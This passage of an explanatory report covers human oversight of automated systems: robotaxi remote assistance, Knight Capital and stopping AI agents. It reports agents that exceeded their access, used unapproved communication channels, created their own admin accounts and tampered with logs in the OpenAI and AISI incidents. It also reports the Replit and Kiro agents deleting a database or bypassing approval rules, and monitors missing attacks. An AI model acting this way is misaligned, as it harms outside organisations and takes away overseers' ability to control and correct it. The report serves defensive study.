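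Engineers can test the stated reason for a model's advice by changing the inputs. If the stated reason is low cooling flow, they give the model the same data with normal flow and see whether the advice changes. Then they restore the low flow and shuffle the alarms. If the advice changes only in the second test, the order of the alarms influenced it more than the cooling flow did.

If two readings each justified the advice, changing one of them in the test may leave the advice the same, but the stated reason could still be real. Changing a single reading can also create a situation that could not occur in the plant, and a model whose advice varies from run to run needs several trials of each version. The test takes too long for an operator to run during an emergency, so engineers have to run it beforehand.

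Even a faithful explanation can mislead if the model is working from a faulty sensor, so the operator still needs the second meter.

Operators also cannot safely rely on misleading explanations being rare. If explanations in a control room were highly misleading 7 per cent of the time, the rate found for frontier models, and each carried the same independent risk, an operator who read 20 of them would have about a 77 per cent chance of seeing at least one highly misleading explanation.

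### What to show in seconds, in minutes and afterwards

When an operator has only seconds, the display should show what to do, how much time is left to do it, and a clear warning if the sensors behind the advice disagree. People read roughly four words a second, so a 60-word explanation takes about 15 seconds to read. Pilots have five seconds to act on TCAS orders, which contain no explanation. This can work because the reasons for obeying are the same every time, so pilots can learn them on the ground.

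If the machine is acting by itself, the operator also needs to see its current state and its next step. The experts in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* felt overwhelmed by the agent's speed when it made decisions itself, and thought they learned more from watching the agent than from reading its explanations. A message such as "Closing valve 3 in 10 seconds" gives the operator time to object, but reading a paragraph about the valve would probably use up that time.

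An operator who has minutes to decide can use the reasons behind a recommendation, as long as they point to something the operator can check. In the resin plant, the panel might display "Cut feed by a tenth. Assumes normal water flow. Flow meter reads low." It could then list the next most likely cause and the reading that would distinguish the two. The panel should show the source and age of each reading, so that the operator doesn't mistake two displays of one sensor for independent evidence.

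These details should not all appear by default. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review from May 2026, found that explanations work better when something specific triggers them, such as low confidence or a risky action, than when they appear continuously. Operators should also be able to ask for an explanation. Operators who agree with bad advice may not ask, so the aid should show the main evidence against any irreversible action even without a request. During an alarm flood, it should hold back everything else.

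After an emergency, people have time to review the full record: the data the aid received, its advice and stated reasons, what was on the screen, what the operator did and what happened next. Engineers can test the stated reasons by rerunning the case with altered inputs. The operator should also learn whether the advice was right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, from September 2026, points out that seeing the correct answer after each case helps people judge both the AI's advice and their own decisions.

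The outcome of an emergency often does not show whether the AI's advice was right. If an operator rejects advice to stop the feed to a reactor and the reactor stays cool, the advice was probably wrong. But if the operator stops the feed, the reactor might have stayed cool anyway. Reviewers who look only at outcomes will therefore credit the advice with preventing accidents that would not have happened. Replaying the fault in a simulator with and without the advice gives a fairer comparison, to the extent that the simulator behaves like the plant.

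## Keeping communication open when many machines need help

The operators described so far each dealt with one machine, or with several in one plant or aircraft. A company that runs self-driving taxis has thousands of vehicles on the road and far fewer people to help them. If one event leaves hundreds of vehicles needing help at once, those people may not be able to keep up, and police and fire crews may be trying to phone them at the same time.

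### Four channels

An emergency in which many machines need help requires four channels of communication. Machines need to be able to signal that they are stuck, and operators need to be able to answer them. Operators also need to talk to each other, so that someone notices when forty separate problems have the same cause. Outside responders, such as firefighters, need to reach an operator who can find the right machine and move it.

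Communication can fail even when the channel is open. During the 2003 blackout, FirstEnergy's operators took several warning calls without realising what was wrong.

Robotaxi companies handle the first two channels through remote assistance, in which a person answers a vehicle's question or gives it directions. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares this to phoning a friend. The questions are often multiple choice, according to a company statement quoted by The Autopian. Waymo's assistants do not steer, unlike a driver who takes over inside a car. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) adds that they do not watch vehicles continuously, and that the driving system can reject their advice.

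In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Some belong to a specialist team that deals with police, fire crews and collisions. One person can cover 43 vehicles only if few of them need help at once. How often they need help is not public. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven American companies, found that all seven refused to disclose the figure.

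The same report discusses latency, the time a signal takes to travel between vehicle and assistant, at length. Waymo's typical one-way latency is 150 milliseconds within the United States and 250 from abroad. This delay matters if someone is driving the vehicle remotely, as Tesla's assistants can do at up to 10 miles per hour. For a stationary vehicle that has requested help, a quarter of a second is trivial compared with the time it may wait for a person to become free.

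### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. The fullest account of what responders experienced is *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed with a state regulator on behalf of the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

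Firefighters reached the substation at 2:20 p.m. and found a Waymo vehicle blocking traffic. They had to move it themselves to make room for other crews. The city's emergency operators took 3,978 calls that day, compared with an average of 2,785, and the fire department had 58 per cent more calls than usual.

Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. The calls took two hours and 36 minutes in total, and the city believes that dispatchers spent most of that time on hold. The calls left them less time for the public. One person stayed on the line for 53 minutes. If that was a single call, the other 30 averaged about three and a half minutes.

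At 5:14 p.m. an ambulance set out for a location near Natoma and 7th Streets, but a disabled Waymo vehicle stopped it on the way. City staff phoned the hotline at 5:28 to ask Waymo to move the vehicle, and again at 5:55 to ask when a field team would arrive. The ambulance reached its destination 40 minutes late.

While that ambulance was stuck, firefighters set out at 5:32 for a fire near Grant Avenue. The city sent robotaxi companies a message to avoid the area and sent a second one five minutes later. The first crew arrived at 5:36, but a Waymo vehicle blocked a later crew. Dispatchers called the hotline at 5:43 about a vehicle completely blocking Grant Avenue, and one of them was still on hold at 5:53.

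The city identified 42 reported incidents involving self-driving vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, up from six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo vehicles blocked public transport, delaying one transit vehicle by 41 minutes. San Francisco's mayor eventually contacted Waymo directly.

Six months earlier, during another emergency on 8 June 2025, dispatchers had made five calls to the hotline, lasting 38 minutes in total, without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

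SFMTA acknowledges that the city's records are a poor measure of the overall effect. Staff created them while running emergency services, so they probably missed many incidents, and delays caused by robotaxis are hard to separate from those caused by the power cut. The ambulance and fire cases are stronger evidence because the dispatch records link each delay to a particular vehicle.

### Waymo's account

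Waymo (2026), answering the same regulator, reported that 829 of its vehicles had operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. The vehicles treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes they first send an assistant a request for confirmation and wait for the answer. According to the company, this caused no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., the number of requests rose well above normal. Assistants took longer to reply, and some vehicles stayed at intersections until the replies came. At about 5:55, Waymo suspended rides and stepped up its efforts to park its vehicles or return them to depots.

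Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published days after the outage, says the vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages.

Waymo also disclosed 1,593 stoppages, stops of at least two minutes in which a vehicle could not proceed without outside help. More than 96 per cent ended with the vehicle driving on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve the vehicle, and some of those vehicles were parked out of the way of traffic. The company said congestion and other drivers caused some of the stoppages, so not all of them happened at dark signals.

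These figures support Waymo's claim that its vehicles could usually handle a dark signal. They also suggest that most of the stuck vehicles needed an answer or a gap in the traffic rather than a tow truck. But they do not measure how long the vehicles blocked the road, because the 96 per cent includes any vehicle that drove on, whether after three minutes or fifty.

Waymo has not published how long its vehicles obstructed traffic. At a city hearing in March 2026, its representatives apologised for the disruption but declined to give those durations or say how many assistants the company had for its fleet, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. SFCTA's summary refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently counting each stoppage as a separate vehicle. Waymo knew of two vehicles that responders had to move, but the city found records of at least four such incidents.

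### How one-minute questions create a queue

A simple model shows how requests can overwhelm a team that normally has plenty of time. The model assumes that 829 vehicles are on the road together, 70 assistants are available, each request takes one minute, and each vehicle drives for eight minutes before it needs help again. The 829 vehicles may not all have been in the area at once, 70 is Waymo's worldwide staffing two months later, and the one-minute and eight-minute figures are invented.

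Each vehicle repeats a cycle in which it drives for eight minutes, waits W minutes for an assistant and gets help for one minute. Together, the vehicles therefore make 829 ÷ (8 + W + 1) requests a minute. The assistants can answer at most 70 a minute, so

829 ÷ (9 + W) ≤ 70,

which gives

W ≥ 829/70 − 8 − 1 ≈ 2.8 minutes.

At any moment, about 199 vehicles are waiting for an assistant and another 70 are getting help, so almost a third of the fleet is standing still even though each question takes only a minute to answer.

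| Driving time between requests | Assistants busy, on average | Vehicles waiting | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 14 | Almost none | Almost none |
| 15 minutes | 52 | Almost none | Almost none |
| 10 minutes | 70 | At least 59 | At least 0.8 minutes |
| 8 minutes | 70 | At least 199 | At least 2.8 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 70 | At least 409 | At least 5.8 minutes |

Requests can quadruple with hardly any effect on waiting times, but a further rise soon produces a queue. The number of busy assistants therefore gives a manager an earlier warning than the average wait, which changes little until the team is almost at its limit.

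How long vehicles waited that evening cannot be determined from the model, because the result depends heavily on the assumptions. Waymo told the Senate that its assistants' interactions with vehicles typically last only seconds (Hawkins, 2026, *Waymo denies using remote drivers after Senate testimony goes viral*). If each request took 15 seconds, 70 assistants would have no queue even with a request after every eight minutes of driving. But those 70 assistants also covered other cities. If San Francisco had 19 of them, roughly its share by number of vehicles, the wait would again be about 2.7 minutes, even with 15-second requests.

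The model also assumes that a waiting vehicle does not cause problems for the others. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noticed from pictures that some robotaxis were blocking others. Assistants may then have to free particular vehicles first, and answering requests in the order they arrive could waste time on vehicles that still can't move. Smith speculated that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could make delays worse than a shortage of assistants would by itself.

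### Asking less and answering in a better order

More assistants would shorten the queue. In the model, it would take at least 93 to keep up with a request after every eight minutes of driving, 23 more than the assumed 70. Keeping that many people idle for a rare blackout would be expensive, and a company could hardly call them in within minutes.

Reducing the number of requests would take fewer resources. Hundreds of vehicles were sending requests about the same power cut, so one message to all of them could have replaced many individual answers. Waymo has since built a way to mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the vehicles more context and reduces their requests. It has also added an internal alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark signals. On the evening of the blackout, 55 minutes passed between the start of the surge and the suspension of rides, so an earlier alert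 could have helped a lot.

A mistake in a message to the whole fleet affects every vehicle. If someone marks a region as having dark traffic lights when half of them still work, vehicles must still obey the working ones. The message should therefore give a possible explanation for a dark signal, but each vehicle should still check every intersection it reaches.

Companies can also answer urgent requests first. In the model, the assistants together finish a request about every 0.9 seconds. A vehicle blocking an ambulance could go to the front of the queue and get an assistant almost at once, and the vehicles behind it would each wait less than a second longer. Waymo told the March hearing that it had created a system for prioritising problems.

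Staff have difficulty knowing which vehicle needs help most urgently. A vehicle may not detect that it is blocking an ambulance, but the ambulance's crew will know, so the hotline is the best source of priorities. In San Francisco, the hotline failed when it was most needed. SFCTA reports that Waymo said a surge in requests from vehicles had slowed both its answers on the hotline and its replies to vehicles. A company can keep such a surge from slowing the hotline by reserving staff for it who do not answer routine requests, however long the queue gets.

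The channel can work when only one vehicle is in the way. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that a police officer at a shooting in Austin, Texas, got into a Waymo vehicle after about 30 seconds. The officer, in contact with the company, took nearly another minute to switch off the automation and drive the vehicle into a parking garage. Waymo said the whole episode lasted under three minutes. That is much shorter than 53 minutes on the phone, but it still took an officer away from an emergency.

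Vehicles also need something safe to do when nobody answers, because a robotaxi that waits in an intersection blocks traffic. Engineers could have it pull over after a fixed wait, if there is room. Smith argues that if a vehicle pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not, it may not deserve to be classed as able to handle its own failures. Pulling over would also help if the outage cut off wireless communication, since no assistant could then reach the vehicle.

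### The school bus in Austin

A quick answer can still be wrong. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle in Austin approached a school bus from the opposite direction. The bus was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. The Waymo vehicle stopped, as Texas law requires.

The vehicle then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the vehicle drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. This account comes from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigators, who had not yet determined the cause.

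Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the robotaxi moved off, so the robotaxi had been more cautious than several human drivers until it received the answer. But Austin's school district has reported at least 19 cases of Waymo vehicles breaking the law around school buses, according to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*. The January incident happened a month after Waymo announced a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles. The safety engineer Phil Koopman writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the district had also asked Waymo to stop operating during school-bus hours, and that Waymo refused.

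Nobody has established why the assistant answered "No". Video delay seems an unlikely cause if it was close to Waymo's usual 150 milliseconds, because the bus was stopped with its signals on. The assistant may have misread the scene, looked at the wrong vehicle or pressed the wrong button.

The wording of the question made such mistakes harder to catch. It combined two questions, whether the object was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so "No" could mean a different kind of bus or a school bus with its lights off. An assistant who could not see the signals clearly had no obvious way to say so with a yes or no. The wording also left out that the vehicle would drive on after a "No".

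A better prompt would offer several descriptions:

- a school bus with flashing lights or an extended stop arm
- a school bus with neither
- not a school bus
- cannot tell

The vehicle would stay where it was after the first and last answers. It could also compare the description with its own camera data. If the assistant chose "not a school bus" but the vehicle's software had detected one with high confidence, the conflict would be a reason to keep waiting and send the question to someone else.

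One mistake is also far more serious than the other, since passing a bus with active signals could kill a child, while waiting needlessly wastes a minute or so. If passing does 1,000 times as much expected harm as waiting, the same reasoning as for an override implies that the vehicle should drive on only when the chance that the signals are active is below 1/1,001, or about 0.1 per cent. A quick "No" from one person is unlikely to justify that much confidence.

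The companies told Markey's office that their driving systems would ignore dangerous advice. The office's report cites the Austin case as a reason to doubt this, and the case shows that one such safeguard failed. It can't show how often the systems reject bad advice, because those cases leave no accident to investigate. Companies could test this by giving their vehicles wrong answers in a simulator, then publish how many the vehicles reject.

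### Repeating a message back

People can catch some mistakes through closed-loop communication, in which the receiver repeats the message and the sender confirms or corrects it. For example, a dispatcher might ask Waymo to move the vehicle at Grant and Sacramento north. The assistant would reply "Grant and Sacramento, moving north", and the dispatcher would answer "Correct". The assistant should also report when the vehicle has moved, because people easily mistake an agreement to do something for confirmation that it has been done.

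If people misheard one message in 50 and repeating messages back revealed nine out of ten of these errors, the share of messages that go wrong would fall from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the real benefit depends on whether the sender listens to the reply.

Accident investigations give evidence of what happens when nobody confirms a message or reports back. At Überlingen, a repeat-back would have revealed that the controller had missed the Boeing pilots' report of their descent, although only 13 seconds remained before the collision. In San Francisco, a dispatcher had to spend time on a second phone call about the ambulance because nobody had told the city when help would arrive.

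Such cases show that an open loop can contribute to an accident, but not how many accidents are prevented by repeating messages back. Investigators study messages that failed and seldom count the ones that a repeat-back corrected.

Repeating a message back also checks only whether it arrived correctly, not whether it was true. In Austin, the vehicle acted on the "No" it received, and repeating the word back would have changed nothing. A confirmation that stated the consequence, such as "The vehicle will now pass the bus. Confirm?", might have helped more, because it would have given the assistant a reason to look again. People who see such a message hundreds of times a day will probably start to confirm it without reading it, so it should appear only for dangerous actions.

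Confirmation also takes time. In the queue of 829 vehicles, adding five seconds to every request would lengthen the average wait by about 54 seconds, because each vehicle also waits through the extra seconds spent on those ahead of it. During a blackout, assistants should skip confirmation for a routine question about a dark signal on an empty street, and keep it for requests involving a school bus or a fire scene.

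Computers can handle some confirmations without using anyone's time. When the city tells a company to keep its vehicles away from a fire, the company's system could automatically reply with the number of vehicles still inside the area, and update it until it reaches zero. A dispatcher would then know whether to send the fire engine down another street. A reply of "message received" would not be enough, because a vehicle may be unable to carry out an instruction it has received.

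### The rules of 2026

On 8 July 2026, the federal road safety agency, NHTSA (2026), sent a public letter to companies that develop driverless vehicles. It had found a clear pattern of these vehicles interfering with responders by driving into emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, or failing to respond to signs such as flares, smoke and traffic cones. NHTSA rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases", told companies to focus on the problem immediately, and announced meetings by the end of the month to hear their solutions. It also promised to keep using its enforcement powers, but the letter sets no response times that a city could hold a company to.

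California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the state's new rules on 28 April. Their requirements for emergency communication come from a state law that took effect on 1 July. According to FindLaw's copy of the law, a company must staff a free emergency line and answer calls within 30 seconds. Responders standing next to a vehicle must also be able to reach a person within 30 seconds through a voice link in the vehicle. That person must be able to immobilise the vehicle, have it move as the responder directs, or let the responder move it.

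If Waymo had met this standard during the blackout, callers would have waited at most fifteen and a half minutes in total across the 31 hotline calls. However, the law sets no deadline for clearing the road once a call is answered. It does require the person who answers to have an overview of all the company's vehicles on public roads. An assistant who normally sees one vehicle's request at a time would need a different screen for this, such as a live map of the fleet.

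The law also lets emergency officials send a company a geofencing message to keep its vehicles out of an area. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. For the fire near Grant Avenue, a message at 5:32 would have required Waymo to give that direction by 5:34, two minutes before the first crew arrived. This could have kept more vehicles from entering. But the deadline covers only the direction, and a vehicle stuck in traffic or waiting for an assistant might not be able to obey it.

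California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires companies that carry the public to link vehicles and assistants through a redundant communications network, and to describe what the vehicles will do if the link weakens or fails. Assistants may handle only the types of request they have trained for. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that Texas will require licences and emergency response plans.

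The California DMV's testing rules require a company to describe how it assigns requests and decides how many assistants it needs. This requirement also applies to deployed robotaxis, but California sets no minimum number of assistants. A fixed ratio of assistants to vehicles would probably be a mistake, since the right number depends on how often vehicles need help and how long each request takes. But a company's description is useful only if it covers days when unusually many vehicles need help. In the model, a company that planned for one request per hour of driving would expect 14 assistants to be busy, while one that planned for the blackout would need at least 93.

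SFMTA wants regulators to go further and require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet, and joint exercises to test them. It also wants companies to disclose the number, length and location of their stoppages. This disclosure may be the most useful of the requests, because a city that knows how long vehicles usually stay stuck can decide whether dispatchers should wait on the hotline or reroute the ambulance.

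## Stopping AI agents during an incident

An AI agent that works through software usually keeps going when it gets no answer, whereas a robotaxi may stand still in the road. The agent's operator may therefore have to stop it while it is editing files, sending messages or moving money.

Operators can't keep up with a fast AI agent by reading its log as it works. Suppose the agent takes 20 actions a minute and records 60 words about each. After ten minutes, an operator reading four words a second will have covered only the agent's first two minutes of work. In those ten minutes, the agent may also have changed a database, an email account and a payment system, each with its own records and staff. Shutting the agent down does not recall emails it has sent or cancel payments it has made.

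### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Fast software caused this kind of trouble before AI agents existed. On 1 August 2012, an automatic trading system at the American broker Knight Capital sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock market. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the SEC, the US markets regulator. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

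Knight had been installing new software on eight servers that split customers' orders into smaller ones and passed them to exchanges. A technician missed one server, which still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Orders meant for the new software switched that function back on. It no longer detected when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more orders to exchanges. The system made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes.

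From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the old function and reported an error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30, or used them afterwards to find the fault.

When the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. The staff's monitoring screen did not show the limit or sound an alert, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account also held trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. At the average rate those positions grew, the account would have passed $2 million in less than a second, so only an automatic stop could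 have kept it within the limit.

Knight had no procedure for halting the system, and its technology staff looked for the fault while the system kept trading. At one point they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly. This brought back the old function on those servers, and they began sending unwanted orders too, even though undoing the latest change is often a good remedy when trouble follows an update.

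Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for every minute the system ran. The SEC concluded that the staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Disconnecting it would have delayed customers' orders, but that was much less harmful than the potential losses, so very little evidence of a malfunction was needed to justify an override. The staff could then have tested their fix while the system was not trading, and they might have found that the fix made things worse.

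### Two incidents in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, each lost control of agents during a test of hacking skill. In both cases, the agents took unauthorised action against real organisations.

OpenAI's technical report shows that its staff had several chances to step in. In late May, an internal team saw an agent communicating with others through an unapproved channel, and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the hacking test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

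On 4 July, the agents' activity brought down an internal server. Staff found signs of an intrusion, took the server offline and revoked the keys and passwords that gave the agents access. Staff resumed the tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the people leading this response did not know how significant the agents' communication was.

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents compromised parts of the systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

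At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, another alert reported unusual activity inside OpenAI. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of the credentials after an intrusion into its systems. OpenAI then told Hugging Face that its own agents were probably responsible, and announced this the next day.

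AISI responded faster once it had an alert. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers from a test system on the morning of 28 July. The team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had submitted malicious code to a real software project. AISI ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. It then reviewed all 122 runs and found unauthorised actions in ten. It told GitHub, which the agents had used, and contacted others who were affected.

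The agents' unauthorised activity began on 25 July, up to three days before AISI noticed. The project's human maintainer kept the malicious code out by refusing to approve it.

The AISI team's problem was also easier to diagnose, because they knew the test and the first run they examined contained something plainly unacceptable. OpenAI's alert on 19 July concerned a service that many runs shared, so responders had to work out which test was behind it. OpenAI's response to its earlier alerts is harder to excuse. One likely reason for the advice on 27 June is that suspicious activity looks normal in a hacking test. What the team had seen in May might have changed that judgement, but the people who needed that information had not received it.

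Neither organisation was monitoring its test live. OpenAI had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI says the current version of that software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. That may be optimistic, because OpenAI has since improved its monitoring using lessons from this incident. An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it.

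Martin sensibly concludes in *Control. Ownership. Perspective* that testers need both live monitoring and the power to stop what they see. Martin also considers the real-world harm negligible, perhaps zero. That seems to understate the harm in Hugging Face's case, since the agents copied private code. AISI found no evidence that its own incident caused harm, and has promised monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen.

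After the most severe alerts, OpenAI's responders must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If this rule had covered the alert on 19 July, the pause would have come by about 12:33. In the five hours after that, the agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. But even in 30 minutes, an agent taking 20 actions a minute can take 600, and Knight would have lost about $300 million. OpenAI eventually wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown without waiting for a person.

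An automatic shutdown depends on detecting the problem. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks all ten times and caught only eight every time.

### Asking permission for each action

Operators can also supervise an agent by approving its actions before it takes them. Coding agents, for example, often ask permission to run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who approve many requests stop paying close attention to them.

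*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test of this, though its publisher, Anthropic, has a product to promote. In the study, 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent and approved or refused its requests. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. This decline fits the attention account of complacency.

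Anthropic's alternative is a classifier, a program that judges whether each action is risky. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. People refused only six that it missed, so using both checks would have stopped 943.

The testers were working in an artificial project with nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been more careless than developers protecting real work. They also knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful. The researchers chose the dangerous commands, and the classifier may do worse on others. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, separately designed attacks to defeat the classifier, which still missed 7 per cent of them after Anthropic improved it.

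Anthropic also reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission requests in ordinary use. This rate alone does not show that users approve requests without checking them, because most requests are probably harmless. By comparison, users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents before starting work. They may often do so because they want something different, but they must at least have read the plan to reject it for that reason.

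It seems better to ask people to approve a plan and then any irreversible actions, with automatic checks on everything in between. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. The automatic checks also need a good way to hand over to a person. Claude Code goes back to asking permission after its classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The user may not have been following the work and now has to judge an agent that keeps attempting risky actions. A short summary of what the classifier blocked would help more than another request to approve a single command.

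### The steps of a stop

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents, including those in July. Turner explains in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that organisations should always be able to halt an agent immediately. Besides ending the agent's program, they may need to cut its network access and its connection to the AI model that decides what it does next.

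Suppose an online shop's agent starts paying refunds to customers who are not owed any. It pays 30 a minute at £40 each, so every minute costs £1,200. The operator should first halt new actions by stopping the agent and cutting its connections. The operator must then separately cancel any payments already waiting at the bank.

The operator also has to decide how much to stop. Axios describes a product from MuleSoft, part of Salesforce, that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. A narrow stop keeps other work going, but only helps if the operator knows where the fault is. If two refund agents share instructions and only one has misbehaved so far, it would be safer to pause both. An abrupt stop can also leave a job half done, for example if the agent has deleted customer records from one database but not yet copied them to another. Engineers can reduce this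 risk by making each transfer a single step that either finishes or has no effect.

The next step is to revoke the agent's access and end its open sessions. This is easier if the agent has its own identity, as the NCSC recommends. If it uses an employee's account, the operator has to lock out the employee too, and investigators will struggle to tell the agent's actions from the employee's. Revoking the credentials the organisation issued may not be enough. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created for themselves.

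The operator then has to check what is still running. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work involving the family of models behind most of the activity. Six days later, the company found another version still running with little traffic. The system that sent the stop command is a poor source for this check, because it may list only the agents it has on record. Network traffic and the bill for computing time can reveal others. In the shop, the operator should look at the payment company's records to see whether refunds have stopped, whatever the agent's status screen shows.

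Operators have to preserve records before repairing a system, because rebuilding it can destroy the evidence of what went wrong. OpenAI kept a copy of the compromised server's storage before rebuilding the server in July. The agent should not be able to alter the records. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs or message logs, and the NCSC advises making logs unchangeable where possible. If logs go automatically to a protected store, the operator can stop the agent without waiting to save them.

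People should notify those affected as soon as they have a plausible reason to think someone is at risk, even if they can't yet explain the incident. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, each company had part of the evidence. The credentials matched, and Hugging Face's investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. The NCSC wants organisations to make their agents' activity easy for outsiders to trace, which would let a victim contact the responsible organisation first.

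Repair includes undoing the damage as well as correcting the fault. The shop may recover some refunds, but customers will remember an email promising them money. Engineers should test a correction away from the live system, and a named person should approve the restart. OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July after fixing the weaknesses it had found, and by the next day the agents had regained access to the internet. Restarting with fewer agents and someone watching would have been a more cautious way to test the repair.

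If several people share the steps, one can check for other running copies while another phones the bank. But someone has to have the authority to begin. Earlier in 2026, the NCSC told organisations to decide, before deploying an agent, who can stop it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. The August advice also suggests running agents only in office hours at first. Otherwise, an agent that goes wrong overnight may keep running until someone comes to work.

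### Access the agent did not need

A serious objection to all this is that a stop button does little if the agent already has access to things it doesn't need. In the simplest case, the loss before a stop is

actions per minute × minutes until the stop × loss per action.

If the refund agent wrongly issues 30 refunds of £40 a minute and its operator takes ten minutes to stop it, the shop loses £12,000. Stopping it in two minutes cuts the loss to £2,400. If the payment system caps the agent's payments at £1,000 an hour, the shop loses at most £1,000 in the first hour, even if nobody is watching. Stopping an agent faster makes no difference when a single action can do all the damage.

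Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, describe two such cases. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a company founder's live database despite an instruction to make no changes, and the founder learned of this only afterwards. In the same year, Amazon's Kiro agent was supposed to fix a bug. It had inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. An Amazon cloud service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours. The people who lost the service had never used the agent, so they had no way to stop it.

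Wang and colleagues studied 695 reported incidents and conclude that what people can see, stop and undo depends heavily on how an organisation deploys an agent, not only on the model. All 12 types of failure they identified occurred both when people took part in every step and when the agent worked largely alone, so asking for more approvals does not guarantee safety. The incidents come from public databases of things that went wrong, so they cannot be used to estimate how often agents fail or how often someone stops one in time.

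The NCSC counts every credential an agent can use as part of the agent's "blast radius", meaning how far the damage could spread. It recommends giving agents only the permissions their task requires, for as short a time as practical, and blocking network connections by default. Its four levels of network restriction range from unrestricted access to no outside connection, with the AI model running on the organisation's own machines. Tighter limits take time to set up and can prevent an agent from doing useful work. AISI had allowed its agents internet access so that they could download tools, but it now requires staff to justify that access for each test.

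The objection is strongest against organisations that install a stop button instead of limiting access. They would still need the button if they did limit access, because limits can fail. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face from an environment that was supposed to isolate them, and its staff then had to find and stop them. In the Replit case, a limit would have been far more useful than a stop button. If the agent had been able to read the live database but not delete it, the founder could have learned of the attempt from an error message.

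## Training operators and testing whether supervision works

When designers rely on an operator to catch a machine's mistakes, they are predicting what that person will notice and do, and how quickly. Engineers can test this prediction before an emergency. Boeing tested only part of its prediction about how 737 MAX pilots would respond, and 346 people died in two crashes.

### What Boeing expected pilots to do

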